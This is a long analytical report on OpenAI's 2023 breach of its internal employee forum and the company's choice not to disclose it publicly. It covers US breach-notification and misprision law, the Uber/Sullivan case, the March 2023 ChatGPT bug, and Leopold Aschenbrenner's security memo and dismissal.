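# OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the debate over when AI companies should disclose incidents

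## What happened at OpenAI in 2023 and how it became public

In 2023, an outsider broke into the internal messaging systems of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and took details of how it designs its AI technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff and board, but not the public or law enforcement. The breach became public on 4 July 2024, when the New York Times reported it.

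The breach was probably small for a corporate hack. By every published account, the intruder got no customer data and never reached the models themselves. It still matters to a wider debate because the intruder did get knowledge about a technology that some OpenAI employees thought could one day endanger US national security in the hands of a rival state. Nobody outside the company had a say in whether to keep the breach quiet or could check its view that the loss was minor. People still argue about whether an AI company should make that choice alone.

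### From the intrusion to the newspaper report

The sequence of events comes almost entirely from the Times article, which other newspapers reprinted. The fullest copy is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The reprint in Malaysia's The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, has most of the same text but lacks the words about the board.

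Two people familiar with the incident told the Times anonymously that a hacker got into the messaging systems early in 2023 and stole details from the forum. Executives told employees about the incident at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco offices in April 2023. They also informed the board, but the date has not been published. The executives then decided against a public announcement, reasoning that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The company did not contact the FBI or any other law-enforcement agency.

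Later in 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, sent board members a memo warning that the company was doing too little to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024, for reasons the two sides dispute. On 4 June 2024 he alluded to the breach in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The Times published its report a month later, about fifteen months after executives had told the entire staff about the breach at the all-hands meeting.

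OpenAI's staff heard about the intrusion in April 2023. It had happened earlier, though how much earlier is unclear. Later coverage has confused the two dates a little. *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken* (Wodecki, 2024) puts the intrusion itself in April.

### What the intruder reached and what stayed out of reach

The Times reported that the hacker entered the forum but not the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. Both hold valuable material, but of different kinds.

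A trained model consists of numbers called weights. Training a large model means adjusting those numbers over a very long and expensive computation, and anyone who copies the final weights can run the model without repeating that work. The weights are stored in one or more files on particular machines, so a thief has to get to those machines and move the data out.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to design and train models, such as which approach worked or which one a team tried for three months and dropped. Researchers remember them and share them in chat messages, so an outsider who reads enough of those messages can learn something useful without seeing any code. By the Times's account, the hacker in 2023 obtained this kind of information. The article doesn't mention weights by name, but they were safe if the hacker stayed out of the systems that house the models.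 A photo caption in The Star says the breach exposed discussions among researchers and other employees but not the code behind OpenAI's systems.

The value of the secrets depends on what the employees had been discussing, which the first reports did not describe. In November 2026, the news agency Reuters reported that the hacker had taken details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest large model. OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had accessed only channels open to the whole company on Slack, a workplace chat service. NDTV carries the full Reuters report, which covers security at OpenAI more broadly, as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*.

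OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and nobody has said whether the intrusion "early" in the year came before or after the launch. The timing matters because a competitor would presumably have paid more for details of the model before its release.

OpenAI evidently mentioned that the channels were company-wide to reassure people, and this is somewhat reassuring, because few companies post their most closely held material where every employee can read it. But it is fairly weak evidence about how sensitive the contents were, because the same Reuters report describes an unusually open workplace. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that the company had in the past kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and that anyone with access to its code could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI and one of the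 five said that the company has since restricted access to sensitive work.

### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI did not deny the Times report. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois mentioned the breach only in passing, while rejecting Aschenbrenner's description of the company's security. In her statement, as printed in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, she described the breach as an incident "which we addressed and shared with our board before he joined the company." Matt Knight, then head of security, also gave the Times an interview. His printed remarks cover the need to hire talented people from everywhere and OpenAI's long investment in security, but not how the intruder got in.

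Over the following days, OpenAI gave other outlets a stock reply. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, quotes an email in which the company said it had told its board and employees the year before and had "identified and fixed the underlying issue". Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach* has nearly the same wording, but refers to an "underlying security issue". The added word suggests a flaw in OpenAI's own defences, though it leaves open whether the flaw was in software, a setting or how employees handled their passwords.

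OpenAI gave its most informative reply to Business Insider. According to *OpenAI's latest reputation problem* (2024), the company said that the breach had not affected any source code repositories, which store a company's code. In Business Insider's paraphrase, OpenAI also said that the hacker was a private individual without government affiliation. The Times had reported more cautiously that executives *believed* the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI may have grown more certain by July 2024, but it seems more likely that the paraphrase dropped a qualifier, since the Business Insider article contains other errors. It wrongly calls Aschenbrenner a former board member, and it says that OpenAI never mentioned the hack to anyone, although the company had told its whole staff.

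### How good the evidence is

Two anonymous people told The Times about an intrusion, a staff meeting and a notice to the board. OpenAI then confirmed on the record that an incident had occurred and that it had told staff and the board in 2023, so the main facts are well supported. The Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement when it published the article, which discloses the lawsuit. That is a reason to read the article's framing with some care.

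The claim that OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the breach is also fairly well supported. The Times reports it without qualification, and OpenAI did not dispute it in any statement these outlets printed, though it disputed other claims that summer. If OpenAI had contacted the FBI, it would have had every reason to say so.

The extent of the damage is less certain. The anonymous sources and OpenAI's spokespeople agree that the hacker got into the forum and no further, but their accounts may not be independent. The Times did not say whether its sources had investigated the breach or had only attended the all-hands meeting. If they were repeating what executives told the staff, then every account of the damage comes from the company's own inquiry, and the agreement among them adds little evidence. SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* called the breach relatively insignificant,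 but likewise noted that outsiders must assume it was no worse than the firm told its employees.

Aschenbrenner is the only named insider to have spoken publicly about the breach, but his account is of little help in establishing what happened. OpenAI says he joined after it had dealt with the breach, which is consistent with Fortune (2025), which reports that he worked there for about a year before he was fired. On that timeline he did not witness the incident, though he may have learned a good deal about it from colleagues.

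The number of articles about the breach does not show that the story was independently confirmed. Reuters' *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024) relays the Times's reporting, as does Morris's *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (2024), published the next day. Jackson and Fox Business both wrote that OpenAI did not inform the FBI because executives saw no threat to national security. The Times reported both facts but did not quite say that one caused the other, though that is a natural reading and may well be right.

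### What remains unpublished

Neither OpenAI nor the reporters who covered the breach have published answers to some basic questions:

- **How the hacker got in.** OpenAI says only that there was an underlying issue and that it fixed it.
- **How long the access lasted, and when OpenAI noticed.** Without either date it is impossible to say whether executives told the staff within days or after months.
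- **Who it was.** Attribution, the work of establishing who carried out an intrusion and for whom, ended as far as outsiders know with "a private individual". There is no name, nationality or motive, and none of the reports mentions an arrest.
- **What the hacker copied.** "Details about GPT-4" could mean a few stray remarks or a thorough account of how OpenAI trained the model. It is also unclear whether the hacker passed the material on.
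- **How OpenAI reached its view of the hacker.** The company may have had good evidence, such as a confession or a traceable account. It may also have had only an absence of signs pointing to a government.

The last of these matters most, because the executives' view that the breach posed no threat to national security depended on it.

A later case at OpenAI shows how much more the public can learn when there is a criminal investigation. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, on a charge of planting it. Within weeks the public knew the suspect's name and age, where the device was hidden, and, from a court filing, what he had allegedly looked up with an internal AI tool. The charging document also included a still from the surveillance video, which AsiaOne's *OpenAI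 employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reproduces. These are allegations, and a physical bug is easier to trace than a remote intruder. Still, prosecutors file such documents only in cases that reach them, and OpenAI did not report the 2023 breach to law enforcement.

### Whom OpenAI told

A company that suffers an incident can decide separately whether to tell each of five audiences. Telling a particular party, usually in confidence, is notification, and telling everyone is public disclosure. OpenAI notified two of the audiences about the breach but made no public disclosure, so the common description of it as having kept the breach secret is only partly right.

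| Audience | Did OpenAI tell them? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | Yes, at the all-hands meeting of April 2023 | Two anonymous sources; OpenAI's statements to Jackson and Fox Business |
| Board | Yes, in 2023, on an unknown date | The same, and OpenAI's statement in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| Affected parties | No report of any notice; executives held that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners | Two anonymous sources |
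| Government | Not law enforcement; the reports are silent on other agencies | The Times article, which OpenAI did not contest |
| Public | No; the Times broke the story in July 2024 | The Times article |

The entry for affected parties is the least clear. If the term covers only people whose own data the hacker took, it may apply only to the employees whose messages the hacker read, and they heard about it in April. A broader definition would include anyone with a large stake in the stolen knowledge. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had an obvious interest in whether details of GPT-4 had leaked, but no one has reported whether OpenAI told it, or what the board heard. Directors would count as informed even if they got only one reassuring sentence, but they would have needed a full written account of the intrusion to question the executives' judgement that the matter should go no further.

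## The case for keeping the breach inside the company

OpenAI's executives reportedly had two reasons for keeping the breach quiet. One was that the hacker had not stolen customer or partner data, which was a reason not to tell the public. The other was that they thought the hacker was a private person without known links to any foreign state, and so not a threat to national security, which matters mainly for whether to tell the government. OpenAI has not published its reasoning at any length, so anyone defending the decision has to supply most of the argument.

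### The reported reasons at their strongest

A breach notice is most useful to people who can act on it to protect themselves. Someone who learns that a thief has their card number can cancel the card. The California Legislature relied on this idea in the state's original breach-notification law, finding that victims of identity theft need prompt notice because they must act quickly to limit the damage. But the hacker who entered OpenAI's forum took employees' conversations about technology. A ChatGPT subscriber who heard about it in April 2023 would have had no password to change or account to watch, and might well have wrongly concluded that their own chats had leaked.

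The national-security reason starts with how little a lone hacker could do with the material. Training a model like GPT-4 takes a great deal of computing power and a team that knows how to use it, which a foreign government could supply but a private individual almost certainly could not. The Times also wrote in 2024, in the article that The Star reprinted, that there was not much evidence that the AI of the day was a significant national-security risk. Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the paper that her company's latest technology would not be a major risk if someone stole its designs, and that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society in someone else's hands. Meta, meanwhile, was giving away the designs of its systems. If the theft of a finished model would have been tolerable in 2024, the theft of some staff discussions a year earlier should have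 been too.

This argument is decent on misuse but weaker on competition between countries, where the worry is that a rival saves months of research. A private individual can also sell stolen material to a buyer with more resources. The argument also assumes that the executives were right about who the hacker was.

### What US law required in spring 2023

The law mostly favored OpenAI. The United States had no general federal law on breach notification in 2023 and still has none, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Each of the fifty states has its own law covering certain types of personal information.

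OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and the California Civil Code's *Section 1798.82* (2022), in the version that took effect on 1 January 2023, applies to any business in the state that holds computerised personal information. The business must tell affected California residents if an unauthorised person acquires their unencrypted information, or if it reasonably believes this has happened. If it has to notify more than 500 residents, it must also send a sample of the notice to the state's attorney general. In 2023 the law required notice in "the most expedient time possible", with no fixed number of days. California has since set a limit of 30 days, according to the law firm Constangy.

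Whether the statute requires a company to disclose a breach depends on its definition of personal information. The definition covers a person's name combined with a social security number, a passport or driver's licence number, a payment card number with the code needed to use it, medical or genetic data, or one of a few other items. It also covers a username or email address with the password that opens the account. It does not cover trade secrets, so the statute would not require the company to tell anyone if a thief copied the complete method for building GPT-4.

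One possible exception is a workplace chat message containing a colleague's passport number or a shared login, which could have triggered the statute. OpenAI would then have owed the affected people a written or electronic notice titled "Notice of Data Breach", and a spoken announcement at an all-hands meeting would probably not have been enough. No published account suggests that the hacker took such information. State lists of covered data differ, so California's statute does not determine what the other forty-nine states require, though none of the lists is aimed at stolen research.

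OpenAI also had no duty to inform the stock market. As InformationWeek's *OpenAI's 2023 Breach Raises Questions About AI Industry Transparency* points out, a private company does not have the reporting obligations of a listed one. The federal rule requiring listed companies to disclose serious cyber incidents within four business days came later in 2023, and a 2022 law on attacks against critical infrastructure still lacked the regulations it needed to take effect. Private companies can still agree by contract to notify investors or partners, but the reports on the breach do not mention whether OpenAI had done so.

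The old federal offence of misprision of felony covers people who fail to report a crime to the police only if they also conceal it. The U.S. Code's *Misprision of felony* section sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for anyone who knows of a federal felony and "conceals and does not as soon as possible make known the same" to the authorities.

Courts have read the section that way for decades. In *United States v. Hodges* (1977), a kidnapping case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that "mere silence" was not enough for a conviction but that an untruthful statement to the authorities was. The Ninth Circuit's 2022 model jury instruction, in place a year before OpenAI's all-hands meeting, reads, "Mere failure to report a federal felony is not a crime." The current instruction, *Misprision of Felony*, keeps that sentence. The prosecution must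 also prove some affirmative act to hide the crime. So a company that discovers a hacker in its systems can generally decide not to call the FBI.

### Where lawful silence ends

The Ninth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Sullivan* (2025) shows how a company's response to a breach can become criminal. According to the ruling, hackers found login keys in Uber's private code on GitHub in October 2016 and used them to download the names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, was already investigating Uber over a very similar breach in 2014. Joseph Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, had testified in that investigation.

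Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the new breach. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked down the hackers, paid them $100,000 and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws in the company's systems, and omitted that the hackers had downloaded data. Sullivan also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not.

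A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, and the appeals court upheld both convictions. He had argued that the agreement made the hackers' access lawful after the fact, but the judges rejected this because authorisation depends on whether the hackers had permission when they got in. He also said he had told Uber's chief executive about the breach, but this did not change the outcome.

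The trial court entered its judgment against Sullivan in May 2023, about a month after OpenAI's all-hands meeting, and OpenAI's lawyers presumably knew the case well. On the known facts, OpenAI's silence was lawful. No published account of the OpenAI breach describes a payment, a deal with the hacker or a false statement to an agency. Sullivan hid Uber's breach from its general counsel, whereas OpenAI's executives told the entire staff about theirs, which suggests they were not attempting a cover-up.

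A false reassurance would have been riskier than silence, because a company with no duty to speak can still get into trouble for what it does say. Merken and Scarcella note that the FTC can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its AI systems by concealing known security weaknesses.

### Other reasons a company might give

There are more general arguments for silence, although no report attributes them to OpenAI's executives.

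Publicity can spoil an investigation, because an intruder who learns that the company has noticed can destroy evidence or change methods. The Justice Department's *Best Practices for Victim Response and Reporting of Cyber Incidents* (2018) recognises that a victim may even choose to leave an intruder's access open for a while to trace the source. It also advises companies to consider showing press releases to investigators before issuing them. California's statute similarly lets a company delay its notice if a law-enforcement agency decides it would impede a criminal investigation.

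This argument only weakly supports OpenAI's silence. Under the statute, the police decide whether to delay disclosure, and OpenAI never called them. OpenAI may have needed some weeks of secrecy for its own inquiry, but executives worried about tipping off the hacker would probably not have told the whole company about the incident.

A public account of how the hacker got in would also have shown other attackers how to do the same while the flaw remained open. This is a good reason to fix the flaw before publishing the details, but not to withhold them afterward. OpenAI says it fixed the underlying issue but has not said when.

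The concern about rivals lasts longer, because internal research keeps its value until someone else works it out or the field moves on. If OpenAI had listed what the hacker read, competitors would have learned which subjects its researchers were discussing, and potential buyers would have learned that a copy was in circulation. Still, a company can announce that an intruder read internal research discussions without describing the research, so this concern is a better argument for a vague notice than for no notice.

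Disclosure can also be expensive for the company. FindLaw's *Discosure Of Security Breaches Required By New California Privacy Legislation*, written when the state's first breach law was new, warns that disclosure can bring class-action lawsuits even where no consumer has suffered actual harm. That risk probably has a strong influence on companies in practice, but it gives outsiders no reason to approve of the silence.

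The best general argument is that members of the public could have done little with the news. California's required form for breach notices includes the heading "What You Can Do", and it is hard to think of anything OpenAI could have written under it. This argument works for ordinary users but is weaker for legislators and for security teams at other AI companies, who might have acted on the information.

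### The ChatGPT bug of March 2023

OpenAI had chosen to disclose a different incident publicly weeks before the all-hands meeting. On Monday 20 March 2023, it took ChatGPT offline because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. By that Friday, it had published a detailed explanation and announced it on Twitter. ForkLog's *ChatGPT outage exposed subscribers’ payment information* (2023) reproduces the post.

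OpenAI's explanation, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, traces the problem to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library. ChatGPT's servers used a shared pool of connections to fetch stored information about users. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection. The next request to use that connection could then receive it, even if it came from a different user. OpenAI also admitted that a change it had made to its own server at 1 a.m. that day had caused a spike in cancelled requests.

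The company also disclosed that the bug might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Most users could not have noticed this. The details included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI said it believed the number of people whose data had actually reached someone else was extremely low, but it contacted the affected subscribers and apologised.

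California law probably did not require that notice. Under the Civil Code, a card number triggers the notice requirement only in combination with a code or password that gives access to the account, and the bug exposed neither a full number nor a code. Names and email addresses without passwords don't trigger it either. So OpenAI seems to have done more than the law required when users' data was involved, though it told the public nothing about the forum breach, where the loss was its own. Both decisions roughly fit the rule that a company should tell people when the data is theirs, which is principled and matches the reason the executives reportedly gave for not announcing the forum breach.

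Two incidents are not much to infer a rule from, though. OpenAI could hardly have kept the bug quiet, because users had already seen strangers' chat titles and the service had gone down. It may also have had legal duties in Europe, where it had users and where data-protection law covers almost any information about an identifiable person. A more cynical rule, "disclose what people will find out anyway", fits the two cases nearly as well. OpenAI volunteered that the bug had exposed payment details, which counts somewhat against the cynical rule, but subscribers who had received someone else's confirmation email might have raised the issue themselves.

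The bug notice also weakens the argument that publishing technical details would help attackers too much. OpenAI published a step-by-step explanation of the fault after patching it.

### Why a private hacker could still be a matter for the FBI

The belief that the hacker was a private individual is a poor explanation for not contacting law enforcement. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The Uber hackers were private individuals looking for money, and the Ninth Circuit described their use of stolen credentials as a typical violation. Stealing trade secrets for anyone's economic benefit is also a federal crime, and a separate offence with heavier penalties covers thefts meant to benefit a foreign government. The FBI investigates plenty of hackers who have no foreign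 link.

The Justice Department advises any organisation that suspects a crime to contact law enforcement "as soon as practicable", and calls the common fears about disruption and damage to reputation "misplaced". To identify an intruder and recover stolen data, investigators can use search warrants, subpoenas and help from foreign police, which a company cannot do alone. The department adds that investigators often need only technical data, try to work discreetly, and do not routinely pass their evidence to regulators.

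OpenAI could reply that this advice has no legal force and comes from a department that wants companies to report. A better reply is that a company that reports a crime gives up some control over what becomes public, because prosecutors decide whether to bring charges and a prosecution creates public documents. One of the Uber hackers signed a plea agreement that became evidence in Sullivan's trial, and the charges against the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 led newspapers to report a good deal about the company's offices and tools. The department can promise discretion during an investigation, but it can't keep a trial secret. A company that mainly wanted to keep its research discussions private could reasonably have seen calling the FBI as a first step towards publicity.

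That is a respectable reason, and it would apply equally to a hacker working for a foreign state, but the Times's sources gave a different one. They said executives thought the incident was not a national-security matter, which explains at most why they felt no urgency. The executives may have dealt with the flaw, thought the hacker was harmless and seen nothing to gain from an investigation. Many companies probably reason this way after a small intrusion.

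### What a company owes when the law is silent

The other weak point is the step from "we had no duty to disclose" to "we were right not to". State breach laws grew out of concern about identity theft. The lack of a duty here mostly reflects that legislators had not considered AI research, so it is little help in judging whether silence was a good choice. OpenAI had also just shown, with the payment details, that it did not regard California's definition as the limit of what it owed its users.

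Some critics thought the silence was unwise as well as unhelpful. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told InformationWeek that people more readily forgive companies that disclose a breach than ones that do what OpenAI did, "which I can only see as trying to hide it". His prediction about reputation looks right, given the coverage in July 2024, but his account of the motive goes too far. Executives who wanted above all to hide the breach would not have announced it to every employee.

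OpenAI's best reply is that every company has to decide which intrusions to disclose. Intrusions are common, and a firm that announced each one would mostly produce notices that nobody could use. It is sensible to disclose those that expose personal data, because the people affected have a definite claim to be told. The company could add that it did not leave the decision entirely to managers with a commercial interest. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, with a mission to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, and the executives told that board about the breach. If anyone inside the company was supposed to represent the public, it was the directors. This is a better defence than most companies could offer, but it holds only if the directors were told enough to disagree.

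The argument for secrecy also justifies the decision in April 2023 better than it justifies the silence in the months that followed. By the end of that year, GPT-4 had been on the market for nine months, and any internal investigation had presumably finished. OpenAI could have published a short account then with fairly little harm. There is no report that the executives ever reconsidered.

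## Employees' fears of Chinese espionage and the memo to the board

OpenAI's executives were reassured because they believed the hacker was a private individual. But according to the Times article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, news of the breach made some employees fear that China or another foreign adversary could steal the company's technology. GZERO Media explained the reasoning behind this fear: if a private individual could break into OpenAI's systems, so could China.

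### What one hacker's success implied

Employees had some reason to infer from the breach that China could also get in. A state intelligence service has more people, money and patience than a lone hacker, so it could presumably have used the same way in. The hacker's lack of government ties therefore makes the breach look worse, because it shows that the intrusion didn't require a state's resources. But the hacker never reached the systems that house the models, so the breach is not evidence that China could have reached them. OpenAI also says it fixed the flaw, and a single intrusion can come from one careless mistake in otherwise decent defences.

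The executives and the employees could both have been right, because the executives were judging whether this intrusion had harmed national security, while the employees were asking what the next one might do.

The Times attributed the worry to "some" employees, so it is unclear how many shared it. It also reported that the breach raised questions about how seriously OpenAI took security and exposed divisions inside the company over the risks of AI. The Times called it "not unreasonable" to suspect Chinese links when someone hacks a US technology company, and pointed to June 2024 testimony by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, about Chinese hackers who had used Microsoft's systems to attack federal government networks. Microsoft is far larger than OpenAI and has dealt with state hackers for much longer, so OpenAI could hardly expect to do better against such hackers.

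Leopold Aschenbrenner made the argument more publicly than any other employee, most fully in Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, the transcript of a June 2024 podcast interview. When Patel asked how hard it would be to steal an AI company's unpublished methods, Aschenbrenner replied that it was "all extremely easy". He said that Google DeepMind rated its own security at level zero on a scale where level four could withstand a state. He also mentioned a recently indicted man who had allegedly copied AI code into Apple Notes, exported it as a PDF and taken it to China. He thought Google probably had the best security of any AI lab and that a start-up's would be worse. In these remarks, he did not describe a particular weakness at OpenAI.

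Aschenbrenner also said of the present danger, "who cares if they steal the GPT-4 weights". He was the company's best-known internal critic on security, yet he roughly agreed with its executives that the theft of a 2023 model would do little immediate harm. He worried about lead time, because he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can, by about 2027 and thought defences against Chinese espionage would take a long while to build. But he also thought people underrated how valuable algorithmic secrets were to a rival state, and the 2023 hacker had taken material of that kind.

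### Aschenbrenner's account

Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany and graduated from Columbia University at 19 as valedictorian. He then worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until it collapsed in November 2022. At OpenAI he joined the "superalignment" team, which sought ways to control AI systems much smarter than people.

In 2023, he says, he wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he thought was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He showed the memo to a few colleagues and a couple of members of leadership, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a "major security incident", he sent it to a couple of board members.

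He says that within days, leadership made it very clear they were unhappy he had gone to the board. Apparently the directors had been pressing them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning for sharing the memo.

He kept his job at first, and OpenAI even promoted him a few months before it fired him. In the spring of 2024, he had a conversation with a lawyer that quickly turned adversarial. The lawyer asked for his views on AI progress, on how much security AGI would need and on whether the government should be involved. He was also asked whether he and his team were loyal to the company, and what he had done in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI searched his digital records, spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him. He says the company told him that it was firing him rather than just warning him because he had already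 been warned over the memo.

This account calls for some caution. Patel introduced Aschenbrenner as a friend. On the day the interview came out, Aschenbrenner also released *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays urging the United States to take AI security more seriously, and he was launching an investment firm based on the same view of the future. Saying that OpenAI had punished him for raising security concerns could help him promote both.

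On the other hand, he gave up a lot of money to be free to tell it. OpenAI fired him shortly before his "cliff", when an employee first gains a right to part of their promised shares. He says the company still offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed an exit agreement, and he refused. He also told Patel unflattering things about himself, including that he had been "probably annoying at times" about security and could have been more diplomatic.

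### OpenAI's reply and the alleged leak

The Information first reported the dismissal, citing a source who said OpenAI had fired two researchers, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. It was unclear what either had leaked. Silicon UK, relaying the story, said the firings followed an internal investigation. Neither report connects Izmailov with the security memo, a modest reason to think OpenAI really was looking for leaks.

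Aschenbrenner says the document he supposedly leaked was a brainstorm about the safety and security measures that companies would need on the way to AGI. He had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback, which he calls normal practice at OpenAI, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI cited a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He considered that timeline already public. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) supports him, since it announced a goal of solving the control problem within four years, or by mid-2027. Still, a target date for solving a research problem is not quite an internal forecast of AGI, and only Aschenbrenner has described the document.

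He says OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming in the investigation because he did not at first remember who had received the document. It also objected to his telling outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that AGI would become a government project.

OpenAI did not respond when a news site asked about his claims in June 2024, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation."

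The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Aschenbrenner says the alleged leak was the offence and the earlier warning over the memo made the penalty heavier. Bourgeois said that Aschenbrenner's concerns did not lead to his departure, which leaves open whether his decision to take them to the board did. A company can welcome a complaint and still discipline someone for going over managers' heads. But if OpenAI held the warning against Aschenbrenner, the memo contributed to his dismissal. The text of the warning might settle part of the question, but none of the published accounts reproduces it.

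OpenAI may have had other reasons for wanting him gone. For *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, Goldman (2025) spoke to more than a dozen people who knew him or his work, and some remembered him as politically clumsy and sometimes arrogant. Two of them said they had overheard him tell the head of another AI company at a holiday party how many AI chips OpenAI had. Both men denied this through spokespeople, and Goldman writes that the alleged remark was unrelated to his dismissal.

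Office politics may also have contributed to Aschenbrenner's firing. After Altman's removal, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding his return. Aschenbrenner says he declined despite pressure to sign, and Gizmodo (2024) did not find his name on a copy with 702 signatures. The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in removing Altman. Outsiders cannot separate these possible motives from the others.

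### Whether his "major security incident" was the 2023 breach

The dates make it doubtful that the 2023 breach was Aschenbrenner's "major security incident", though readers of the Times would naturally assume it was, because the paper wrote that he had alluded to the breach on the podcast.

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | The hacker enters the employee forum | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
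| April 2023 | Executives tell the staff | Honolulu Star-Advertiser |
| 2023, month not given | Aschenbrenner joins the superalignment team at or near its start | Patel; Goldman |
| 5 July 2023 | OpenAI announces the team | OpenAI |
| 2023, month not given | He writes the memo and shows it to colleagues and leaders | Patel |
| A few weeks after the memo | The "major security incident", then the copy to board members and the HR warning | Patel |
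| April 2024 | OpenAI fires him | Goldman |

Aschenbrenner's starting date matters most here. In the interview, Patel remarked that the superalignment team "had just started" when Aschenbrenner came to OpenAI, and Aschenbrenner did not correct him. Goldman likewise writes that he joined a "newly launched" team, but also that he reappeared at OpenAI "just months" after FTX collapsed, which fits the spring slightly better than the summer.

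Companies commonly set the vesting cliff at one year. If OpenAI did so, and fired him in April 2024 just before he reached it, he started no earlier than April 2023. A start in late spring or early summer would fit all of this evidence, as well as OpenAI's statement that it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined.

But Aschenbrenner says he wrote the memo before the incident, while he was an employee. If he and OpenAI are both right, the incident happened after OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 breach, so it was a different one. The two could be the same only if OpenAI is wrong about when he joined or he is wrong about the order of events. He didn't say so, but he may have learned of the 2023 breach a few weeks after writing the memo and later spoken as though it had just happened.

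Some evidence supports the other side. The Times had two inside sources, and it linked his remarks to the breach. Bourgeois also named "this incident" among the things he had mischaracterised. But she was answering a newspaper that had apparently made the link already, and a company has little reason to volunteer that its critic may have meant some other incident. The Times's statement that he sent the memo to the board "after the breach" doesn't show which incident prompted it, because the statement would be true in either case.

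A footnote to the words "major security incident" in Patel's transcript does not settle whether Aschenbrenner meant the 2023 breach. According to the footnote, an item formerly linked there was not the incident he meant, but it does not identify the item or the correct incident. If the link was there when the transcript first came out, it cannot have led to a news report of the 2023 breach, because there were none until July. If someone added the link later and it led to the Times article, the footnote would mean that Aschenbrenner was referring to a different incident.

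The two incidents cannot be shown to be the same, and they probably were not. If they were separate, OpenAI had another security incident in 2023 or early 2024 that no one has publicly identified. Aschenbrenner called it "major", but others at the company may have thought it trivial.

His story is therefore evidence of how OpenAI's leaders reacted when an employee took a security complaint to the board, but it does not show that they punished anyone for questioning their silence about the 2023 breach.

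### The dispute over foreign staff

Aschenbrenner says an HR employee told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was "racist" and unconstructive. Nobody else has publicly confirmed the remark. In its published replies, OpenAI did not address the remark specifically but said it disagreed with many of his claims.

How unreasonable the remark was depends on what he wrote in the memo, which is not public. Fear of Chinese government spies is not prejudice against Chinese people, and China's intelligence services were an obvious threat to plan for. The accusation makes little sense if the memo dealt only with hackers and weak access controls. But if it proposed closer scrutiny of Chinese colleagues, HR had a legitimate worry, even if the HR employee put it badly. As the Times noted, federal and California law prohibit OpenAI from denying people jobs because of their nationality.

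Knight, the head of security, defended open hiring to the Times. He said the company needed "the best and brightest minds" and added, "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out." He has a strong case. By some measures China produces almost half of the world's top AI researchers, and policy researchers told the paper that shutting out foreign talent could significantly slow American progress. A ban on hiring any foreigners might also have kept out Aschenbrenner, who came from Germany.

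Knight's answer is less satisfying on the risks, since he did not say how OpenAI would "figure those out". OpenAI could do a lot to reduce them without considering employees' nationality. It could limit each project's documents to the people working on it, watch for unusual copying and run the same background checks on everyone. Ending the broad internal access that Reuters described would have hindered a spy of any nationality, as well as an outsider with a stolen password.

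Nationality is also a poor guide to who will steal. The engineer charged with planting the recording device at OpenAI is a Saudi national. If the charge is true, a policy aimed at Chinese staff would have missed him. Hiring rules also have little to do with the 2023 breach, because by every account the hacker came from outside the company.

### Going to the board

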